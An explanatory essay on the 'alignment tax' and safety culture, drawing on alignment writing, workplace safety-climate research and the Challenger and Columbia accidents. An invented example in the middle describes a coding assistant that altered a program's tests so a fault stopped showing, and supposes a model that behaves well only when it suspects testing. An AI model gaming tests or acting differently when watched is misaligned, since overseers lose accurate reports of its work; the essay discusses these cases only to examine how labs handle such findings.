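# Does describing safety as a cost to capability weaken safety culture in AI labs?

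## What do "alignment tax" and "safety culture" mean?

The alignment tax is the extra time, computing power or money needed to build an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one, or the performance lost by doing so. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend, without causing harm. Some papers call this tax the "safety tax". The term "alignment tax" is used by companies and research groups that build large AI models and have to decide how much testing and corrective training a new model gets before release.

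Safety culture is an older term, from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. It means an organisation's lasting values, habits and assumptions about safety. Whether talk of a tax can harm such a culture depends more on people than on models. If researchers and managers mostly hear safety described as something that takes away from capability or speed (the "cost framing"), they may give it less priority than they otherwise would. But they may not, since an engineer can know exactly what a safety margin costs and still insist on it.

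Capability is also different from usefulness. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, which developers usually measure by test scores. Usefulness is how much the model helps the people who use it, which includes how reliable it is. A model that scores a point lower on a mathematics test but stops inventing references has lost a little capability and probably gained usefulness. The same alignment work can therefore look like a loss or a gain, depending on which one someone reports.

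### Paying the tax or lowering it

The earliest use listed in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano wanted an AI that was competent and robustly tried to do what he wanted. When those goals conflict, the alignment tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also attributes the idea to Yudkowsky, and credits Christiano with popularizing the phrase.

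"Alignment tax" originally had a fairly narrow meaning. Christiano had split the job of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on the world. Rohin Shah noted in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019) that the tax applied to alignment, not competence. It was the extra technical work of getting a system to try to do the right thing. Later writers broadened the term. The most careful attempt to sort out what it covers is *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Leike counted the cautious content limits on the company's DALL·E 2 image generator as a tax because they made the product harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

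Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it. Shah placed part of AI policy work here, since better coordination makes it easier to take on extra safety work. The other is to reduce the tax. EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists two ways to do this: advance the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align, or make existing algorithms easier to align.

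A developer's safety budget is the amount of usefulness or speed it is willing to give up for safety. The developer builds the aligned system when the tax fits within this budget, so Christiano's two responses are to raise the budget and to lower the tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, another site where alignment researchers write, describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", aligning a system loses no performance, so even a developer with a budget of zero has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so no budget is large enough. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

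Leike gave reasons to expect small budgets. If several companies have similar models and one accepts weaker performance on some task for the sake of alignment, customers who care about that task can move to a competitor. Even without competitors, a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* adds that before a release, people can easily imagine a faster rival getting there first or the precautions turning out to be unnecessary, but find it much harder to imagine the accident those precautions would have prevented.

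So the people who spread the phrase were mostly worried about whether developers would adopt alignment methods. They called alignment costly because they wanted someone to reduce the cost or accept it. That motive matters when judging the phrase, but it doesn't tell us how the words sound to a product team that has never heard of Christiano's talk.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, measured the alignment tax in experiments. The researchers added a long text before their language models' input, containing fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They then ran ordinary capability tests with and without the text, and took the difference in scores as the tax. In the section headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they reported that small models wrote worse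 computer code with the text, while the largest models wrote better code, which was a bonus rather than a tax. They cautioned that heavier alignment methods might still reduce capability.

### Performance, resources and difficulty

The phrase "alignment tax" now has at least three meanings, and much of the argument about it is between people who mean different things by it.

Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax as the performance a given model loses when it is aligned. Leike defines this more precisely. Suppose an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and a more aligned version scores Z′. The performance tax on that capability is positive if Z′ is less than Z, and negative if Z′ is greater. Each capability is measured separately, so a model can get worse at translation and better at coding, and a single number may not describe both changes. Leike also proposed expressing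 the loss in money, by measuring how much extra computing power the aligned model needs when answering to raise its score from Z′ back to Z. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, its computing cost doubles, and the tax is 100%.

"Alignment tax" can also mean the time and resources that alignment work uses up. Leike divided these into development taxes (researchers' hours, computing power, pay for the people who rate a model's answers) and time-to-deployment taxes, the time it takes to get from a raw model to one aligned enough to release. A company that spends four months on alignment has used up that time and money even if the finished model turns out better. A reader commenting on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, observed that whether this is a sacrifice depends on what else the company could have done with them. If it knew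 of a cheaper way to gain the same capability, then choosing alignment work still cost it something.

The third meaning is how much harder it is to build a safe advanced AI than a dangerous one, which has little to do with any model that exists today. Another commenter on the same essay distinguished this difference in difficulty from the average effect of alignment work on AI's usefulness, and pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even while a safe advanced AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

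Suppose the shortest route to a dangerous advanced AI takes ten years of work and the shortest route to a safe one takes fourteen, a gap of four years. Then someone discovers an alignment method that makes models more capable as well as better behaved, so its performance tax is negative, and every developer adopts it. The method helps careless projects as much as careful ones and takes two years off both routes, leaving eight years and twelve. The gap is still four years, and the dangerous AI is two years closer. A method narrows the gap only if it takes more time off the safe route than off the dangerous one.

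In reply to the comment, the essay's side accepted that alignment research can improve capability without making safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, and hoped for techniques that would do both. Leike's argument that more capable models will at some point outgrow the techniques that align present ones is another reason to expect the gap to persist. A low alignment tax today is weak evidence about the tax on a system that humans struggle to evaluate.

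A manager who says the benefits of alignment work outweigh the effort may be right about this year's product, but the claim may mislead staff if they apply it to the harder problem. Confusing the two also makes it easier to present capability work as safety work, which is called safetywashing. The essay, though optimistic, lists safetywashing as a real concern.

### What employees read as the priority

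The expression "safety culture" spread after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, when an international group of nuclear safety advisers used it in their report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, published in final form in 2011, defines a nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit themselves "to emphasize safety over competing goals". This definition assumes that safety competes with other goals, so a nuclear operator can say that safety reduces output and still have a safety culture, as long as its actions put safety first.

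Values and assumptions are hard to measure, and psychologists who study workplaces have mostly measured safety climate instead. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how high safety ranks against goals such as speed and output. Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, date the concept to 1980. Researchers measure it by survey. Mazzetti and colleagues asked construction workers in northern Italy how far they agreed, from one to five, with statements such as "Workers and management work together to ensure the safest possible conditions." In practice, the terms "culture" and "climate" often overlap. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, observe that what specialists in industrial safety call culture matches what organisational scientists call climate. Most of the usable evidence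 is about climate, so claims about culture in AI labs generally have to rely on it.

The psychologist Dov Zohar has described how production pressure, the pressure employees feel to put output or deadlines first, damages safety climate. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Gil Luria (2005) observe that employees face many policies and practices, many of them inconsistent, and can't act on all of them. So employees look for a pattern that reveals what the organisation really wants, and they find it most efficiently in situations where two goals conflict. They learn much more from how managers treat a safety rule when production is behind schedule than from whether managers follow it on a slow day.

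Zohar and Luria give the example of a supervisor who has workers disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind. The company may still declare safety its priority (the espoused priority), but its decisions show that output comes first, at least in that supervisor's group (the enacted priority). If this happens repeatedly, workers infer that safety ranks low and that working fast will bring them more reward and support than working safely. The practice alone is enough for them to infer this, provided it is "unequivocal and stable".

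They also explain why an immediate boss may have more influence than the chief executive. People give too much weight to frequent, immediate consequences. A supervisor hands out praise, criticism and desirable assignments every day, while pay rises and annual reviews come late and are uncertain. This suggests that staff at an AI company learn more from how a research lead reacts to an awkward test result than from the safety policy on the company's website.

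Words matter in Zohar and Luria's account, since praise and criticism are among the daily consequences. But in that account, staff interpret those words alongside everything else a manager does, so the cost framing can change behaviour only if it affects that interpretation.

### The claim, in steps

The worry about the cost framing amounts to a chain of cause and effect:

1. People in a lab describe safety mainly as a cost, and staff come to see safety and capability as rivals.
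2. Staff conclude that safety is the one that ranks lower.
3. They report fewer problems, run fewer tests and take up less safety research.

The weak point seems to be the inference that staff will rank safety low because they see it as competing with capability. The NRC's definition presupposes competing goals and places safety above them. Zohar and Luria likewise treat safety and output as normally competing in the short term, though they allow that the two may support each other in the long run. The argument therefore holds only if describing safety as a cost leads staff to rank it lower, rather than just revealing a conflict they would have noticed anyway. The word "tax" might have that effect, because people ordinarily try to keep taxes low and seldom think of a tax as part of what they are making. But the word could also suggest an obligation, since most people pay their taxes and know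 that they must.

It is easier to believe that ranking safety below other goals affects how employees behave. Mazzetti and colleagues give the standard view that where productivity takes priority over safety, employees treat safety as secondary.

A harder problem is that the cost framing seldom appears without other pressures on safety work. In a lab where alignment work delays releases, people will talk more about delay, and the lab may also give bonuses and promotions to those who ship on time. If its researchers then neglect safety, the delay or the rewards could be the whole cause, and the talk only a symptom. Removing "alignment tax" from the company's slides would change neither the delay nor the rewards. Isolating the effect of the framing would require changing only the description while keeping the delay and the rewards fixed.

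In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company is testing a coding assistant due for release in a week. In six of two hundred trial runs, the assistant failed to fix a fault in a program and altered the program's tests so that the fault no longer showed. The researcher can't tell whether this would happen only in the trial or also to customers, and finding out would delay the release by a week. The manager agrees to the delay. In every version of the example, the delay and the researcher's pay and prospects are the same, and only the manager's description of the extra week changes.

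In one version, the manager calls the week a cost and says the company can spare it but will lose sales and some of its lead. The researcher gets the time, but also learns that the finding has used up some of what the company can spare. When the next odd result turns up in one run out of two hundred, the researcher may wonder whether it is worth asking again.

In another, the manager treats the week as part of the product's quality, since a coding assistant that fakes its results is not finished. Finding the fault then counts as product work. This framing helps less with a problem no customer would notice. Suppose the assistant behaves well only when it suspects that someone is testing it. If the customers are happy, the researcher can't easily argue that quality requires a fix.

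Or the manager may say that the company does not release a model with an unexplained result of this kind, and that the release will be postponed until someone explains it. The week is then a condition of release, so the researcher does not have to argue that it is worth the money. But the rule applies only if the result counts as one "of this kind", and a team in a hurry has a motive to decide that it doesn't.

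If the chain is right, the cost version should make the researcher slower to come forward next time. Zohar and Luria's account gives a reason to doubt that this effect would last. Staff learn that safety comes first from a manager who grumbles about the cost but grants the week every time, and they learn the opposite from one who praises quality but ships on the original date. After a year with either manager, the wording probably has little effect.

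A manager's words may have more influence when there is no record of past decisions to show what the company prioritizes. A single decision cannot reveal a stable priority, and a researcher may be new to the company or have found a kind of failure that nobody there has seen before. The manager's description of the week may then be most of the evidence the researcher has.

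## What happens in hazardous workplaces when safety and output seem to conflict?

The middle step in the argument against the cost framing is that employees who think safety ranks low also behave less safely. Psychologists have tested this for decades, usually in places such as steel mills, hospitals and building sites. They ask employees how seriously the employer takes safety, then compare the answers with how safely people behave and how often they get hurt.

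### How closely behaviour follows safety climate

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what makes people work safely. It reported each relationship as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relationship, and adjusted it for the imprecision of the questionnaires. Among individuals, perceived safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour, across 31 samples and about 15,300 people. Among whole work groups and organisations, the correlation was 0.51. These are fairly strong for this kind of research, but a correlation of 0.49 means that perceived climate statistically accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in behaviour.

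The link with accidents and injuries was weaker, at −0.14 for individuals and −0.39 for groups. Injuries are rare and depend partly on luck, so one worker's record is weak evidence. Some of that luck averages out across a group. Shared opinions are also better evidence of how a company treats safety than one worker's opinion, which may reflect a bad week. If the whole crew thinks the company doesn't care about safety, the company has probably given them reason to.

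Christian and colleagues also separated the safety behaviour that employers require, such as following procedures, from mostly voluntary behaviour, such as speaking up, helping co-workers, blowing the whistle and proposing safer ways to work. Safety climate correlated more strongly with voluntary behaviour than with required behaviour, both among individuals (0.59 versus 0.48) and among groups (0.59 versus 0.40). The margins of error overlap, so the differences could be due to chance, but the researchers had predicted them. Employees have to follow the rules whatever they think of management, but they have more freedom to decide whether to mention a problem that no rule covers.

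The group-level results give no sign that flattering self-reports explain these correlations. Most of the studies rely on what employees say about themselves, and at the individual level 92% of the measures of behaviour and injury were self-reports. Someone who likes the employer may give flattering answers about both the company's safety and their own. If that produced the correlations, they should be weaker when the information about behaviour comes from somebody else, but among groups they were stronger. The correlation with safe behaviour was 0.69 when observers or records supplied the data and 0.59 when employees did. For injuries it was −0.42 with medical and official records and −0.21 with self-reports. Some of these figures come from only two or three samples.

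It is harder to tell whether a poor safety climate or the injuries came first. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, and an accident can change what employees think of their employer. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore sorted studies by the order of events. Across 11 samples, a better group safety climate predicted fewer later injuries (a correlation of −0.24). Across 10 samples, injuries predicted a worse climate afterwards (−0.29). Climate and injuries therefore probably influence each other about equally. The results also varied widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a good safety climate may not predict fewer injuries.

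They then looked at separate parts of safety climate. The most dependable predictor of later injuries was whether employees thought management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30 and a much narrower range (−0.41 to −0.18). In four small samples, groups that rated safety communication more highly went on to have slightly more injuries, though the margin of error includes no effect. This roughly fits Zohar and Luria's account, in which employees discount what managers merely announce. But managers' safety practices also predicted almost nothing (−0.09), which fits the account badly.

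### When an organisation pushes both safety and production

Christian and colleagues counted work pressure as one part of safety climate. That is reasonable if pressure and neglect of safety always go together, but it means we can't see what happens when they don't. Everyone in an AI lab could easily feel rushed and still believe that management cares about safety.

*Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately in a survey of 1,375 employees, about 84% of them men. They worked at 33 small and medium-sized organisations in construction, transport, energy, health care and other sectors.

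Employees rated how often they did risky things, such as "Ignore safety regulations" or "Fail to use protective equipment", from 1 (never or almost never) to 5 (very often or always). They used the same scale for workload, including how often their job required them to work very fast. They also rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 16 statements about safety climate, such as "Management considers safety to be important". Five more statements covered production pressure, including "The main focus of this organization is on production—Everything else is secondary." The researchers averaged the answers within each of the 33 organisations to give it one score for safety climate and one for production pressure.

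About a fifth of the variation in risky behaviour was between organisations, and the rest was between people in the same organisation. Safety climate and production pressure together explained roughly two thirds of the variation between organisations. Employees scored 0.197 points lower on risky behaviour for each extra point of safety climate, and 0.439 points higher for each extra point of production pressure. Heavier workloads also went with more risk-taking, but this link was weaker in organisations with a good safety climate and stronger in those with high production pressure.

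Production pressure also made less difference where the safety climate was better (interaction coefficient −0.324). The table shows what the coefficients imply for an employee with an average workload. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above or below the average organisation, which is about 0.75 points for safety climate and 0.6 points for production pressure.

| Expected risky behaviour (1 to 5) | Low production pressure | High production pressure |
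|---|---|---|
| Poor safety climate | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Good safety climate | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Employees take noticeably more risks only where pressure for output is high and the safety climate is poor. Risk-taking is about the same in the other three combinations of pressure and climate. If this is right, staff at a company that pushes hard for output can behave nearly as safely as staff at a relaxed one, provided they believe their company takes safety seriously.

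Such companies seem to exist. Across the 33 organisations, the correlation between safety climate and production pressure was only −0.13, which was not statistically significant, so the pressure employees felt was a poor predictor of how they rated their company on safety. If pressure automatically led employees to believe that safety came last, the correlation should have been strongly negative. This counts against the claim that employees who see safety and output as rivals will rank safety lower.

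With only 33 organisations, however, the observed correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true correlation of anything from about −0.45 to 0.22, so a moderate negative relationship could have gone undetected. Among individual employees, the correlation was −0.17, which was statistically significant with a sample of 1,375 but still weak.

The wording of the questions matters more. The safety statements quoted above covered whether management considered safety important, but not whether it considered safety more important than production. An employee could sincerely agree both that management values safety and that production comes first. The study is therefore good evidence that production pressure can exist alongside real concern for safety, but weaker evidence that it can exist alongside putting safety first, which the definition of safety climate requires. The statement that everything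 else is secondary also makes the production pressure measure partly reflect how employees think management ranks production against safety. So some of the effect of pressure on risky behaviour may come from employees concluding that safety comes second, which is what critics of the cost framing worry about.

The size of the effect may not generalise either. Across the organisations in Ghezzi and colleagues' survey, the correlation between production pressure and risky behaviour was 0.60. Christian and colleagues pooled three earlier samples of work groups and found a correlation of −0.35 between work pressure and safe behaviour. Among individuals, it was only −0.14.

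### When employees think safety gets in the way

In the studies described so far, researchers asked about safety and pressure separately. A few researchers have asked whether employees feel that the two conflict, which is closer to the belief that people might pick up from hearing safety described as a cost.

McLain and Jarrell (2007) wrote about the compatibility of safety and production in hazardous occupations, which Ghezzi and colleagues explain as the extent to which working safely also helps get the job done. When compatibility is low, employees have to choose which goal gets their limited attention and effort. A worker may perceive a conflict because a supervisor keeps complaining about safety rules, or because the guard on a machine really does slow it down. A correlation between perceived conflict and unsafe work can't show which of these caused the perception.

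According to Ghezzi and colleagues, Jiang and Probst (2015) found that a sense of conflict between safety and output did more damage to attitudes towards reporting accidents in work groups with a strong productivity climate, and less where the organisation emphasised customer service. The customer service result is a little surprising, since customers can be a source of pressure too. Perhaps thinking about customers gives people a reason to care about faults that thinking about quotas does not, but that is a guess. The productivity result suggests that the same belief can be fairly harmless in one team and harmful in another, depending on what the team rewards.

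Production pressure also seems to discourage reporting. *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate* (Lee, Tomas and colleagues, 2023) cites Probst and Graso (2013), among others, as linking high pressure to more accidents and more unreported accidents. Underreporting can be substantial even in ordinary conditions. Beus and colleagues mention a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing incentives.

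Safety records are hard to interpret if pressure to produce both causes accidents and discourages people from reporting them, because the official count may stay flat while the workplace gets more dangerous. An AI lab that counts the unusual test results its researchers report would have the same problem. A falling number might mean that the models are improving, or that researchers have learned such reports are unwelcome before a launch.

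Pressure can also make work less safe without changing anyone's opinion of what the company values. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples with more than 186,000 people and found that demanding work was associated with burnout, and that burnt-out employees worked less safely. A supportive environment helped most consistently across the industries they examined. Lee and colleagues studied a more immediate effect, lapses of attention and memory, by surveying 176 US workers twice, a month apart. Workers under more production pressure reported more lapses, and those with more lapses reported more injuries. The association between pressure and lapses was stronger where employees thought their colleagues feared losing valued parts of their jobs.

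When a survey finds more risk-taking under pressure, some of it probably comes from tired people making mistakes. Changing how managers describe safety would not fix those mistakes. *Behaving safely under pressure* (Bronkhorst, 2015) similarly found that work pressure was directly related to how safely more than 6,000 Dutch health-care workers behaved, and that a good safety climate offset only some of the harm.

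The evidence on pressure and conflict is also less independent than it might seem from the number of papers, because the psychologist Tahira Probst is an author of four of the studies described here (those with Ghezzi, Lee, Jiang and Graso). That is no reason to distrust them, but the evidence would be stronger if the main results came from several unconnected groups.

### Which findings should carry over to AI labs

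None of these researchers recorded whether managers described safety as a cost. Their surveys show fairly well that employees who think safety is a low priority behave less safely. The surveys can't show whether managers' wording causes that belief, although one randomised trial of supervisors' messages comes closer to testing this.

The work is also very different from AI research. Most of the surveys concern injuries to the workers themselves. An electrician who skips a precaution may get a shock, and so has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the boss. An AI researcher who skips a test usually puts other people at risk, perhaps people who will use the model a year later. Even Bronkhorst's hospital study was about the safety of staff, not patients. In Christian and colleagues' collection, the sample closest to a research lab covered 920 university laboratory workers, from faculty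 to janitors, and it too relied on self-reports.

Safety climate could matter more in an AI lab because the work isn't physically dangerous. Researchers who don't need to protect themselves have fewer reasons to be careful when management seems not to care. Personal conviction can motivate some of them instead, but a lab can't count on everyone having it.

The results on voluntary behaviour should apply best to AI labs. Christian and colleagues defined it as behaviour that supports safety in the wider organisation without making the employee safer. For example, a researcher might report that a coding assistant tampered with its tests in six runs out of two hundred, even though the report doesn't protect the researcher and there may be no rule requiring it. If safety climate is linked at least as strongly to this sort of behaviour as to wearing a helmet, the absence of physical danger in AI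 labs is not a good reason to dismiss the research.

The finding that a good safety climate weakens the effect of production pressure may also apply to AI labs. It probably holds because people have limited time and look to the organisation to learn which shortcuts it will tolerate. These reasons have little to do with bodily injury, and they also apply to someone deciding whether to run another week of tests. But the finding rests mainly on 33 organisations, so it is reasonable to expect the same in AI labs but not established, and the coefficients should not be applied to them.

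Findings about safety knowledge may apply less well to AI labs. Mazzetti and colleagues found that construction workers who perceived a better safety climate also saw more risk in their work and knew more about safety, and that this was associated with safer behaviour after a training course. People on building sites mostly know what a safe practice looks like, but AI researchers still disagree about which test results are warning signs, so a lab with an excellent safety climate might put a lot of effort into the wrong precautions.

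The injury figures are the least useful for AI. Labs have no steady count of small accidents to compare with a safety climate survey, and the harms that worry people most may come long after the decisions that caused them. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, and the average period was about nine months. A survey of an AI lab today would probably be a poor predictor of harm several years from now.

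In a factory, injuries change what employees believe about safety, so a crew that wrongly thinks its plant is safe will sooner or later get evidence that it isn't. Accidents are scarcer in AI labs, and a team may not get that evidence for years. The way managers describe safety could therefore have more influence in an AI lab than in a steel mill. Engineers whose decisions put other people at risk are a better comparison for AI teams than workers who risk injury themselves, and several major accidents have left detailed records of how such engineers reasoned.

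## How did schedule pressure change engineers' judgement before major accidents?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because cold might stop the O-rings from sealing in time, but Thiokol's managers recommended launching later that evening.

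Like AI researchers, these engineers had to judge a new technology from incomplete tests. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned most of the people involved, so we can follow the argument in detail.

### Who had to prove what

Thiokol's engineers had little data on how cold affected the O-rings. The worst leak of soot past the seals had come on the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for this launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the used boosters, told NASA in a teleconference that cold would make the rings slower to seal. Someone asked him for figures, and he had none. Someone else pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C).

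Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached at least 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, called the advice appalling but said NASA should not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until "next April". Mulloy told the Commission that the remark had been taken out of context. He explained that NASA had no temperature rule for the joint, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said such a rule needed careful thought because it might ground the shuttle until spring.

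That is a reasonable thing for a manager to say, but a few hours earlier Thiokol had been talking about waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy treated the same worry as a rule that could cause months of delay. A precaution that takes months seems to need much stronger evidence than one that takes an afternoon, and the engineers didn't have that evidence.

Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection. He later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the joint would fail, and Lund realized only days later that the burden of proof had been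 reversed.

The default had changed from keeping a shuttle on the ground until someone showed that it was safe to launching it unless someone showed that it was unsafe. Doubt that would once have been a reason to wait therefore became a reason to launch.

Lund had an obvious motive to explain away his change of mind, but Boisjoly also described the reversal of the burden of proof, and something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell said it could not assure NASA that ice on the launch pad was harmless, and NASA went ahead. The Commission's formal finding on the burden of proof concerns this ice, which did not cause the accident. It found that NASA seemed to want a contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch".

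It is much less clear that Mulloy's choice of words changed anyone's mind. Mulloy had met nobody outside the Kennedy Space Center in Florida who heard his remark about April, so it may never have reached the engineers in Utah. Mason testified that NASA's comments made little difference to managers and probably affected the engineers more. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. NASA might therefore have got its way however it phrased the request.

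### How damage came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the Challenger disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She had at first taken the launch for a typical case of misconduct. The official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but NASA's own documents pointed to a different explanation.

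The mistake developed over years. Boosters sometimes came back with damage that nobody had predicted. Each time, engineers found a local cause, fixed it, and ran tests suggesting that the joint could tolerate damage of that size. They then classed the joint as an "Acceptable Risk", a label every component needed before launch. Most later flights came back undamaged. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, and came to accept slightly more. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal something that was once a warning by their own standards.

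Vaughan found that managers had followed the rules for passing safety concerns upwards before the Challenger launch, although the Commission believed they had broken them. Following every procedure had reassured people that their conclusions were sound. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters, but not a catastrophe. This counts against the simplest explanation, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and put the schedule ahead of the crew's safety.

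Vaughan still gives the schedule a large role, because it narrowed the options engineers saw before they consciously weighed them. NASA had persuaded Congress to support the shuttle by saying that frequent flights would let it largely pay for itself. Stopping flights for long tests therefore hardly seemed like an option, even to uneasy engineers.

Schedule pressure also weakened the engineers' case the night before Challenger's launch. They set their own deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. In the rush, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the argument. The engineers had the data to plot temperature against booster damage for every launch, but nobody did so until after the accident, when two investigators made the chart and found a clear link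 with cold.

### When foam stopped being a safety problem

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing the seven people aboard. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced how staff came to accept debris loss.

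| When | How NASA treated foam damage |
|---|---|
| Early flights | An "In-Flight Anomaly", which staff had to investigate and formally close |
| 1990 | Also a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights |
| 1992 | NASA launched the next shuttle before closing the anomaly |
| 1993 | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | Foam hit a booster, and managers recorded only an "action", due after the next launch |

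Staff had moved the foam problem from safety to maintenance, where the main question about a damaged tile is how long it takes to replace, so they already thought of damage as a delay. They could take each of these steps without anyone arguing that fixing the foam cost too much.

Managers also treated past success as proof of safety. Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last, they accepted the argument that foam was no more likely to come off than on earlier flights, although the Board pointed out that it was also no less likely. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would stay on the part of the tank at issue, but the Board later found that it had come off there on about one mission in ten.

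The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, which meant ten launches in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Managers praised workers for every spare day they found in the schedule, and nobody wanted to be the one to say that NASA couldn't meet the date.

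*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that the Board's chair, Admiral Harold Gehman, said every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. NASA's stated priority no longer matched the one it acted on, and the managers may not have known.

While Columbia was still in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked about the foam mostly to find out what it meant for the next launch. She called the earlier argument for flying with foam loss "lousy", but had not challenged it at the meeting that accepted it. The Board concluded that the programme was mostly concerned about the threat to the schedule rather than to Columbia.

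### Drift without a decision

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a general model of this kind of change. In it, work takes place inside three limits, beyond which the organisation runs out of money, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency to keep the organisation solvent, and workers look for easier methods to keep their workload bearable. Both efforts move the work towards the limit of safe operation.

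Work can become dangerous without anyone choosing danger. People try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save time or effort. They see those savings at once, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident, especially when several safeguards protect the same system. If one safeguard weakens, the others hold, and nothing visible happens. Eventually an ordinary change in conditions, such as a cold morning, pushes the system past the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns would counter this movement toward the limit only for as long as someone kept them up, and he preferred to make the limit visible and help people work near it.

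The booster joint fits the model well. It had a second O-ring behind the first, and damage to the first had never destroyed a shuttle. Thiokol's final case for launching relied on the second ring, although NASA had classed the joint since 1982 as a part without a backup. But the model is hard to refute, because an investigator can say after any accident that the work had drifted. A similar organisation may have drifted just as far and avoided an accident by luck.

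The Boeing 737 MAX is a less clear example. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. Like NASA, Boeing relied on past success instead of new proof, but the MAX version differed in important ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences.

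"Suppress" implies a deliberate decision, but Vaughan found nobody at NASA who had knowingly accepted a disaster. Kroll and colleagues discuss the Boeing case in one short paragraph based on earlier work, and don't describe what Boeing's engineers said to each other. The case is some evidence that business pressure can reduce safety work, but it isn't evidence about the effect of calling that work a cost.

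### Did the pressure cause the bad judgements?

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, which leads to hindsight bias. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes this bias as a focus on what people did wrong instead of what made sense in their circumstances. The inquiries also leave out the flights that went well. NASA flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, many of them on tight schedules. Without comparing those missions with ones on looser schedules, we can't say how much schedule pressure raised the risk.

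The Node 2 deadline can't have started the change in how NASA treated foam, because NASA staff were already calling foam a turnaround issue in 1990, about eleven years before anyone set the deadline. The deadline may have influenced the last step, in October 2002. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no doubt that the high-pressure environment affected Columbia, but said only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions about the foam.

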